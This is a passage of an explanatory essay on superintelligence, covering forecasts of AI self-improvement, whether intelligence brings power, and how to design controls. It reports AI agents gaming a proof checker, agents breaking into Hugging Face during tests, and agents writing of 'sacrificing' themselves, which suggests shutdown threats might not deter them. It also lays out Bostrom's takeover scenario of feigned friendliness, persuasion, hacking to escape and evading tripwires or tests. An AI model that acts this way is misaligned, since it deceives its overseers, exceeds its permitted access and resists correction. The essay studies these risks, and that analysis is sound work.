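Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error either way. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly 10¹³ tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the around 500,000 tokens that AI models produced, in one set of tests, on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. It applies only if AI reaches expert level without becoming more expensive to run. Even then, 20 million copies may do far less than 20 million times the work of one, as the experiments with teams of agents showed.

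A simple model shows how growth could accelerate even though ideas get harder to find. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labor:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

A higher *β* means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a higher *λ* means extra researchers help more. With a fixed number of human researchers, *E* is constant, and the percentage growth rate of *A* falls whenever *β* is above zero. But if AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so *E* grows along with *A*. The exponent on *A* becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*, and the percentage growth rate rises if *λ* is larger than *β*.

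Chan and colleagues use average values of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, taken from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

This calculation shows what could happen after AI takes over all AI research, but it is not a forecast. It assumes no shortage of computing power or data. In two of the three areas, the range of uncertainty includes values at which progress would slow down instead. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

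A *λ* of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, because it means doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6. Economists usually assume that output would less than double, since researchers duplicate one another's work. But that assumption alone wouldn't prevent the acceleration. If *λ* were 1 and *β* were proportionally lower, reaching ten times today's pace would take just under two years.

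Thorstad's evidence about Moore's law shows that *β* is above zero, which both sides accept. They disagree about whether the supply of AI researchers would grow fast enough to make up for it, so the evidence doesn't settle the question.

### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues collect some of these figures. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power that goes to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

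Having AI write 80% of the code doesn't make research five times faster, because people still have to choose what to try and wait for results. Estimates of the speedup vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff thought Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. In a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such estimates can be badly wrong. A 2025 study found that AI tools reduced programmers' productivity.

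Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. Their reasoning goes round a loop:

1. If algorithms become 1% more efficient, new models gain about 0.065 points on the Epoch index.
2. If each point makes research 15% more productive, those 0.065 points make it about 1% more productive.
3. Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually brings about 1% better algorithms.

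At 15% per point, each round of the loop therefore brings as much progress as the last. Above 15%, each round brings more, and progress accelerates by itself.

The real figure seems to be lower than 15% per point. If AI had no effect on productivity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and made people four times as productive 16 points later, each point raised productivity by about 9%. If the true speedup was only twofold, each point added about 4%. For each point to add 15%, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

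The threshold may still be close. The 9% is an average, and later models have probably added more per point than earlier ones. The threshold is also a rough estimate. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, rather than threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the fourfold speedup would already be enough. Chan and colleagues think that AI has not yet reached the threshold but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

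Writing and testing code quickly is also only part of research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering themselves and still wrote papers that experts rejected. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. But AI is also getting better at judgment. Researchers at Anthropic compared AI models' decisions about what to do next in a project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

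### What could slow progress down?

Experiments may be the most serious obstacle to an explosion driven by software alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. A million AI researchers with no more computers than researchers have now would wait a long time to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues say the available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. But researchers can already learn a good deal from small experiments, and AI might get better at choosing which experiments to run. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle the question.

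Data could also run short. According to one projection, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can get around this by practicing on problems that are checked automatically, but in biology a model may have to wait weeks for a laboratory result. AI research is closer to programming in this respect, so AI might improve very quickly at developing AI and much more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

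Money and electricity matter most to forecasts that depend on ever larger computers. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but they still rely largely on outside investors, who could stop funding them. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If other firms don't benefit, they won't keep paying for larger systems. Power is a problem because data centers need it in one place and new supplies take years to build. Local opposition adds to the delay, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

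Developers also need a way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some of them objected and tried to alert the organizers. In a process that automatically kept whatever scored highest, cheating like this would raise the scores without making the systems more capable. Judging whether a new system is better gets harder once AI is more capable than the people who check its work.

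Governments could also slow progress deliberately, especially after a serious accident. Competition between companies and between countries makes this harder, but a forecast based only on technical trends leaves out that possibility.

Any of these obstacles could matter just by slowing progress. Effective compute compounds, so if its growth slowed from 10 times a year to 5 times a year, the total after five years would be smaller by a factor of 32.

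### What do the dated forecasts assume?

In July 2026, Ord told the interviewer Wiblin (2026) that an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible, and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists mistakes he thinks forecasters make, such as treating AI research as just programming. Others expect major changes by 2028, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who made his forecast in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues quote it alongside the results of a panel METR surveyed in August 2025.

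| Forecaster | Forecast | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | By mid-2028, AI can do AI research projects that take experts months | The length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every three months |
| Jack Clark | 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor | AI masters every part of the research, including the parts it now does badly |
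| METR's panel | Experts say 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute will be growing three times as fast by 2029 | Judgments made before the evidence from 2026 |
| Genewein and colleagues | Effective compute could grow 1,000-fold by the end of the decade | Hardware, spending and algorithms keep up their recent pace |
| Ord, speaking to Wiblin | Human-level AI could easily take more than ten years | Present trends may not continue, and research involves more than programming |

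These forecasts are about different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. AI could complete months-long projects in 2028 and still be unable to run a whole research program. Clark's forecast is about what a system could do, and a company might have such a system without letting it build anything. Effective compute is an input, and a 1,000-fold increase in it might or might not be enough for human-level AI. None of the five forecasts gives a date for superintelligence.

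The forecast by Chan and colleagues is the easiest to check. They call it tentative, and it relies on a trend only about two years old, in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles about every three months. Before 2024, it doubled about every seven months. Suppose a system could do one day's work in September 2026. By June 2028, it could do about 128 days' work at the new rate but only eight at the old one. We should therefore learn a lot about which rate is more accurate from a few more months of measurements.

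The probabilities in the table also depend on what happens first. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. They put it at 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. So even people who expect AI to become an excellent researcher can doubt that progress would suddenly speed up.

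### Why can't forecasters say what it will be able to do?

A chess player who knows that an engine is rated far above her can be almost certain of losing to it, but she can't predict which moves will beat her. If she could predict every move, she could play those moves herself, and the engine wouldn't be stronger than she is.

Forecasting a superintelligence involves the same difficulty. A forecaster might have good reason to expect a system to be better than people at finding software flaws, yet be unable to name any flaw it will find. If they could, programmers would already have fixed it. The forecaster also can't list every method such a system might use, since some of the best may be ones nobody has thought of.

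Even for less advanced systems, overall progress is easier to predict than particular skills. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. The system improves gradually, but to someone who only sees whether it finishes the job, it seems to gain a new ability suddenly. To predict when this will happen, a forecaster would have to know how many steps the job has and which are hardest for the system. Genewein and colleagues note that some of the sudden jumps researchers have reported may likewise come from how the researchers scored the tests.

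The chess player has some advantages over the forecaster. She knows the rules, so she can rule out illegal moves, and she knows that the engine is trying to checkmate her. She can also judge its strength from the results of thousands of earlier games, although even a strong record can hide a weakness like KataGo's. A forecaster has no such record for a system that nobody has built, so even the claim that it would be better than humans overall is a prediction.

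## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

A machine could be far better than people at planning and still have little effect on the world. To change anything, it would need tools, money or people willing to act for it. Some work also takes time however fast anyone thinks, so a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster might finish a research project only five times faster. But several routes to power depend almost entirely on thinking and communicating, and by 2026 AI systems were good at some of the skills involved.

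### People and gorillas

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom uses this comparison in his 2014 book to argue that intelligence brings power. He thinks humans dominate because of their brains, so if machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, humanity's fate might depend on the machines.

A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, another chapter summary from the reading group on Bostrom's book, paraphrases the argument that greater intelligence brings greater power: slightly better mental faculties let humans pass on culture better, which made them successful, and therefore much greater intelligence would bring extreme power. The same participant asks why general intelligence should explain this success. If humans became powerful by passing on knowledge, power may come from better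 language, storage and retrieval.

This objection changes the explanation more than the conclusion, because machines can also learn from what people have written and pass on knowledge by copying themselves. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that much of the knowledge in organizations is tacit. Employees pick it up on the job and nobody writes it down, so a machine can't learn it by reading.

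*Superintelligence 8* quotes a different objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom points to a fairly small increase in brain size that brought a huge gain in power, but Davis objects that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. An elephant's brain is roughly 10,000 times as heavy as a mouse's, yet elephants don't control what happens to mice. Davis asks whether a supercomputer might stand in the same relation to us.

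One answer is that elephants never began to build up knowledge over generations, while a machine that can do science starts with everything humans have learned. Davis is still right that we can't conclude from a single jump in power, from apes to people, that a further increase in intelligence would bring another.

The comparison also leaves out that people design AI systems, can test them before using them and can switch them off, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. Humans would start with nearly all the power, so Bostrom has to explain how a machine could gain some of it.

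### Six abilities that could bring power

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers", mental abilities that would be especially useful to a machine trying to take control of the world.

| Ability | What a machine could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, or talking people into releasing it |
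| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power, or escaping from its operators |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance or spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

The machine wouldn't need all six skills at the start. If it were good at AI research, it could give itself social skills, and if it had money, it could hire people with the skills it lacked. In the scenario Bostrom describes, the machine first improves itself, then makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to be friendly. It acts openly only at the end, perhaps beginning by killing the people who could oppose it.

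Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. A machine that could out-hack any single person would not qualify if the world's security experts, working together with AI of their own, could keep it out. The same system might therefore have a superpower if nobody else had anything like it, but not if it had ten rivals of similar ability.

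Bostrom also thinks that an agent with human-level intelligence could take over much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about catastrophic risks and unopposed. If so, other agents are mostly what keeps an ambitious agent from gaining power, and extra intelligence is useful largely for overcoming them.

### What helped the conquistadors?

Small groups have sometimes overcome much larger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares write on If Anyone Builds It that even small intellectual advantages can bring large practical ones. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. Daniel Kokotajlo argues at greater length in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that a small force with a tiny share of the world's resources, and only somewhat better technology, strategy and diplomacy, can occasionally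 conquer a large region quickly.

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* presents the conquistadors as counterexamples to the idea that a new AI system would need godlike intelligence to defeat everyone else. That idea seems to follow because the system would probably start in a laboratory, with little money and few resources.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, which checks the argument against history books, found that the Aztecs gathered very good intelligence about Cortés from the moment he arrived. But they didn't appreciate what cannons and Spanish boats could do until they had seen them in action, or how important pikes were against cavalry.

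Disease and local allies also helped Cortés, and neither had much to do with being clever. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor. Tens of thousands of non-Spanish soldiers helped besiege the city, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. According to *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, the Tlaxcalans gained benefits from the alliance such as exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms.

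The way the Aztecs ruled may have made such alliances easier. Gardiner explains in *The Aztec Empire* that they controlled their provinces through tribute and trade instead of occupying them. This was cheap and needed only a small standing army, but it left subject cities with their own rulers and soldiers, who could change sides.

Afonso de Albuquerque's conquests are a better test of the argument, because disease gave the Portuguese no comparable help in Asia. He captured the ports of Goa and Malacca in 1510 and 1511 with only one or two thousand men, thanks largely to ships and cannons. But he took ports and sea routes and left the great inland empires alone. Failed expeditions are also easy to forget. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived.

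These cases are good evidence that a small force can win without overwhelming superiority, but they are poor evidence about intelligence, since the winners were no more intelligent than the losers. They won because of their knowledge, equipment, luck and allies. Cortés could not have beaten a united Mexico, so he joined one side of an existing conflict. The precedent is more worrying in one way, because a machine could likewise offer its services to one company or country against another.

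### Are the most powerful people the most intelligent?

Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), he admits that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The claim that intelligence brings power is also nearly empty under this definition, because the definition already includes power.

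If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the claim is substantive, but the evidence for it looks weaker. Physicists, for example, don't run the world. Patel argues that political leaders are powerful because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them, not because they can out-think everyone. He sees a stronger link between intelligence and power in whole societies. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete human ones in the usual capitalist ways, and thinks this is a more accurate picture of the future than a single AI outwitting humanity.

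Readers raised two good objections. One asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. Power may require charisma, ambition and a taste for risk as well as intelligence. If so, the most intelligent people won't be the most powerful, even though intelligence helps. We also can't learn much about a mind far outside the human range by comparing people with one another. Height matters in basketball, even though the tallest professionals aren't always the best.

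The other objection is that Patel's point about societies also applies to AI. An AI system can form a group by running more copies of itself, without having to recruit others as a person would, and the copies may communicate more easily with one another than with people. But the experiments with teams of agents showed that present systems are still bad at getting more done with extra copies.

### Do tools and institutions matter more?

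Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence fits on a single scale. They think that anyone asking how AI will affect the world should measure power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. In their view, modern people can alter the planet's climate because their knowledge, tools and technology, rather than their brains, are better than those of their distant ancestors.

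Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep becoming more capable, perhaps indefinitely. But they separate two steps that others often treat as one: a capable system first has to gain power, and only then can people lose control of it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop the first step, so they concentrate on ensuring that a powerful system has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stop the first step by limiting what AI systems can access and are authorized to do.

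They also argue that institutions slow technology down. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, reorganized the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

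The AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known critic, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and emerge so capable that any list of things it can't do will be irrelevant. A simpler reply is that people invented their tools and institutions by thinking. On this view, intelligence brings power through technology, so a more intelligent machine could invent better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people also needed centuries of trial and error.

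Both sides have a point, because "external" limits are of different kinds. An AI can't make a mouse grow up faster by improving itself. But a law or a custom limits only those who obey it or can be forced to. Kapoor and colleagues discuss how AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. A company has to run those trials because regulators won't let it sell the drug otherwise, but someone using AI to make a poison doesn't need a regulator's approval. Institutions could therefore delay the benefits of AI more than some of its dangers.

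### What if thinking is only part of the work?

Suppose a ten-year research project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of building equipment and running experiments. A machine takes over and thinks 10,000 times faster than people, the speed Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that physics would allow. The eight years of thinking shrink to about seven hours, but the other two years remain. By Amdahl's law, which applies to projects as well as to computer programs, the speedup is

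1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10,000) ≈ 5.

Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times faster. The result depends heavily on how much of the work is thinking:

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speedup | A ten-year project takes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| 80% | 5 times | 2 years |
| 95% | 20 times | 6 months |
| 99% | 99 times | 5 weeks |
| 99.9% | 909 times | 4 days |

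A proof in pure mathematics is near the bottom of the table, and a trial of a new vaccine is near the top. This may be one reason some of AI's most striking results in 2026 were in mathematics and programming.

The calculation assumes that the machine would carry out the same project, only faster. A better thinker might find a design that needs half as much equipment and half as many experiments. The physical work would then take one year instead of two, and the whole project would be ten times faster. To gain much more than a factor of five, the machine has to reduce the physical work, which requires it to be cleverer, or at least to use its extra thinking time well.

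Physical work takes time and energy because it involves moving matter. Genewein and colleagues list this among the limits on any superintelligence, and add that some arrangements of matter may be impossible to build with finite space and energy. But today's factories are far slower than the fastest possible builders. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can become a billion bacteria in ten hours, given enough food. A machine might learn to make useful things as quickly, but it would first have to use the laboratories and factories that people have already built.

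### A week that lasts 190 years

A mind running 10,000 times faster than ours would still have to wait a week for the results of a seven-day experiment, and that week would seem to it like 70,000 days, or about 190 years. It could spend the wait on other problems, or its operators could pause it until the results came in. It could also work out in advance what to do after every likely result, so that the next experiment could begin at once.

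Running experiments in parallel can save a lot of time. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is infected and the test takes a week. Testing one sample at a time could take 19 years, while running 1,000 tests at once would take a week. A cleverer laboratory could also finish in a week with only ten tests run at once. It numbers the samples from 1 to 1,000 in binary, which takes ten digits, and makes one pool for each digit by mixing a little blood from every sample that has a 1 in that position. The infected sample's number has a 1 in each position where the pool tests positive and a 0 in the rest.

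Better thinking has cut the number of tests from 1,000 to ten, but the answer still takes a week. The method works only because the laboratory can choose all ten tests in advance. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, 20 week-long experiments take 20 weeks, however many laboratories there are. Giving a drug to ten times as many people for one year also cannot show what it does to people after ten years.

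Simulation can eliminate the wait when the rules are known and easy to compute, as in chess, which AlphaZero mastered in a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with self-driving cars, which also improved by learning from experience. That took more than two decades, because the cars had to drive on real roads and developers couldn't let them drive much more until they were safe enough.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that every experiment involving weather, living things, economies or societies can be simulated precisely enough. A simulation contains only what its designers know or can infer, so it won't reveal a drug's unknown side effect unless that effect follows from something they have already included. Scientists also need real experiments to check whether they can trust the simulation. Running simulations takes time too, and one that runs for a day would keep the fast mind waiting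 for 27 subjective years.

Kapoor and colleagues treat computer-based drug testing as an open question and want researchers to identify the obstacles to it. Such testing could replace many early experiments without replacing the final trial in people, and this alone would save years.

### What more thinking can't reveal

Some questions stay unanswered because the evidence is missing, a problem Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski discuss in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Recent American election polls often get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. Suppose exactly 2% answer and half of them support a candidate. True support could be anywhere from 1%, if everyone else opposes the candidate, to 99%, if everyone else is in favor. Contacting a thousand times as many people doesn't narrow this range if the same share answer.

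Pollsters still get useful results by assuming that people who don't answer resemble similar people who do. That assumption may be wrong, and thinking harder about the 2% can't show whether it is. Dominitz and Manski argue that only a stronger assumption or a different kind of data can help. Medicine has a deeper version of the same problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who takes drug A would have done on drug B at the same time. Randomized trials get around this by comparing groups, but some patients drop out or don't take their pills.

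Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI will handle missing data better than people do. They may be too pessimistic about finding other kinds of data, since a machine that can read millions of documents may find records that a human researcher would never look at. But where no record exists, the machine would have to guess or collect the data itself.

In chaotic systems such as the weather, measurements can never be exact enough to predict far ahead, because small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the error doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a good forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors at small scales grow faster. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

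A machine doesn't have to predict a system far ahead to influence it, though. A cyclist can't predict every wobble of the bicycle but stays upright by correcting each one. A machine that reacted quickly to events could likewise do well in a chaotic world. It would only have to cope with uncertainty better than its rivals, who face the same limits.

### Playing chess without solving it

Some problems, such as telling whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running, are impossible for any program to solve in every case. Others are solvable in theory but seem to need impractical amounts of computing. These limits usually apply to finding perfect answers or handling every possible case, so a superintelligence would not necessarily run into them soon.

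Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions. A computer that examined a billion billion of them each second would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years to finish, more than 200 million times the age of the universe. Nobody has solved chess, and perhaps nobody ever will. Programs still beat every human player, because they only need to make better moves than their opponents.

Genewein and colleagues stress that sheer computing power did not make this possible. Searching every line of play fails even in chess. Programs became strong by learning to recognize which moves deserve attention and to judge a position without playing it out to the end.

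Hard problems can also be manageable in the cases people care about. Finding the shortest delivery route is hard in general, yet researchers have found a route through one set of 85,900 points and proved it is the shortest. Programmers can often prove that a particular program will finish, and they can write programs in a style that guarantees it.

Some supposed limits may not be real. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain basic logic problem always grows exponentially with the problem's size. If a refutation holds, some problems are easier than most experts believed, although they could still be too hard to solve in practice.

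Worst-case hardness matters more when someone deliberately picks a hard case. Modern encryption relies on this, since the designer chooses a problem that attackers should find hopeless. But an intelligent attacker might instead look for a mistake in the software or persuade an employee to reveal the password.

Genewein and colleagues point out that the known limits don't show whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure aging, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1750. Answering each question would require a separate study of how the system involved works.

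### Which routes to power need little physical action?

Hacking, persuasion, trading, software development and AI research can all be done on a computer with an internet connection. The slow experiments and factories described above would barely delay a machine that worked this way, at least at first. When it needed physical work done, it could pay people to do it.

The evidence from 2026 is strongest for hacking. AI found nearly one thousand flaws in Linux of a kind that lets someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it, and AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests that year. The same skill also helps defenders, because the system that found the Linux flaws drafted repairs for them. Whether AI makes hackers more powerful therefore depends partly on whether people install repairs before attackers can use the flaws.

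AI has already done better than champion debaters at changing people's opinions in text conversations. Talking a guard into opening a door would be much harder, and other people can warn the target of a machine's persuasion. In AI research, systems now do much of the engineering but still do badly at open-ended projects. None of these abilities comes close to what Bostrom calls a superpower, an ability that exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined.

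Making money is more complicated, because money is useful only while others accept it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worries about a trading program that gathers trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would shut its stock markets before letting one trader become that dominant. This is probably right if the program grows rich quickly and openly, but it is less reassuring if it spreads the wealth over thousands of ordinary-looking companies.

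People might also give a machine power. If an AI system manages a company's purchasing well, the company has a reason to let it manage hiring too, and competitors have a reason to copy the company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to limit this, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Market pressure should work against systems whose faults show up in ordinary use, but it would do little to stop a system that performed well for years while it had aims its owners didn't know about.

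## What follows for designing controls?

People currently control AI systems mostly by checking their work and correcting their mistakes. This gets harder as a system becomes more capable than the people checking it, so Bostrom thinks designers will eventually have to rely on giving machines the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what machines have the power to do, and they think ordinary engineering can do this. The two sides can agree on many safeguards, but a few policies would help if one side is right and do harm if the other is.

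### Which premise does each lesson need?

The argument for superintelligence has several lessons for designers that rely on different premises, so someone who rejects one premise can still accept some of the lessons.

The most basic lesson is that a safeguard shouldn't depend on a system staying near human ability. A company that has its best programmer read everything an AI writes is relying on her to notice any fault the AI could introduce. This lesson depends on the first three premises, that brains have limits, that machines don't share them, and that more processing keeps making machines more intelligent. It applies to each skill separately, so it matters before anyone builds a superintelligence. AI already out-argues champion debaters in text conversations, which is a reason to distrust any safeguard that an AI could defeat by persuading one employee.

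Human reviewers may also be too slow, and this follows from the first two premises alone. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words, while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 3,000 years to read them all. A company can use software to pick out the passages worth reading, but then its safety depends on that software.

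Intuitions about people may mislead anyone who watches a machine for signs of trouble. Managers know that a dishonest employee may look nervous, spend more than he earns or worry about prison, but a machine needn't do any of these things. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. By September, Anthropic had disclosed smaller break-ins by its own models. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the group, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), so a threat to shut down any one of them might not have deterred it.

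This lesson depends on the fifth premise, that a machine's mind doesn't have to resemble ours. According to the orthogonality thesis, great skill is also no evidence of good aims. But neither idea implies that a machine must be unlike us. Language models share many human habits, so human intuitions may often work on them, but nobody knows in advance where those intuitions will stop working.

The five premises alone don't show that safeguards have to be ready before the gap opens. That also depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, engineers can develop each safeguard when they see a need for it. If it improves as fast as some forecasters expect, a safeguard that takes two years to develop could come too late. The case for having safeguards ready early also depends on the fourth premise, because early mistakes matter most if a system has enough power to make them permanent. When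 society can recover from a failure, engineers can learn from it, as aircraft designers learn from crashes.

Much of the public debate is about these last two points. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the risks are manageable, with Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about things like how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

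### Why would limits only work for a while?

Bostrom's 2014 book divides safeguards into two families. Capability control limits what a system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants. He describes four kinds of capability control:

| Method | How it works | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Operators restrict the system's contact with the outside world | Someone has to read its answers, and it may persuade them to help it |
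| Incentives | Operators arrange rewards and penalties so that cooperating is the system's best option | The system finds another way to get the reward |
| Stunting | Designers restrict its computing power or information | It becomes less useful, or works out what they left out |
| Tripwires | Automatic tests shut it down if they detect dangerous behavior | It recognizes the tests, or its operators fix the symptom and restart it |

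Bostrom thinks these methods can only be temporary, mainly because a machine is useful only if it affects the world. Operators could seal a machine in a vault and never read its output, but then they would have no reason to build it. As a machine became more capable, operators would want to give it more ways to affect the world, and each of these would become riskier.

Competition also makes control harder. A careful company can confine its own system, but not a rival's. If many groups can eventually build a superintelligence, one of them will probably give it more freedom.

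Bostrom still sees a use for capability control, since it could protect people while they develop and test a machine's aims. His argument that it is temporary is weaker for machines with narrow jobs. A system that only writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check could stay confined indefinitely and still be very useful.

### Giving a machine the right aims

Motivation selection also comes in four kinds. Designers can write down the machine's goals or rules directly. They can give it modest goals, such as answering questions while affecting the world as little as possible. They can have it work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act on that. Or they can start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a simulated human brain, and make it more intelligent.

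It is easy to specify a goal incorrectly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, so it kept circling to hit the same targets and never reached the finish line. Anyone watching could see the mistake, but a far more capable system with the wrong goal might seem to behave excellently until that goal and the intended one required different actions.

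Testing can help, but ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the system could still fail about three times in every 1,000 actions, which would be 3,000 failures a day if it took a million actions daily. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. If it can tell when it is being tested, even a million clean tests may reveal very little about how it behaves at work.

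### What if it only answered questions?

One way to avoid the problem of aims is to build a machine that has none, and so would have no reason to resist being switched off. Unlike an agent, which chooses actions to achieve a goal, a non-agentic system would only provide information and leave people to act on it. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool" like Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals.

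But a plan can be dangerous even if the system that produced it wants nothing. Bostrom gives the example of a search program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program found a circuit that the researchers thought couldn't work. It was a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The program was only searching a large set of designs for one that passed the test, and some of those designs passed in ways nobody had imagined. A search for the quickest way to end an epidemic could likewise produce a plan with a disastrous side effect that its readers miss.

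Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose an AI announces a 95% chance that a bank will collapse, and the bank collapses because customers rush to withdraw their money. If the AI had announced a 5% chance, the bank would have survived. Either forecast would be accurate, so training the AI to be accurate doesn't favor the one that saves the bank.

The greatest difficulty may be that agents are more useful than non-agentic systems. A programmer can turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having another program carry out the answer. Companies already build agents from language models in roughly this way. A non-agentic design therefore protects people only as long as nobody turns it into an agent.

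### Will it let people switch it off?

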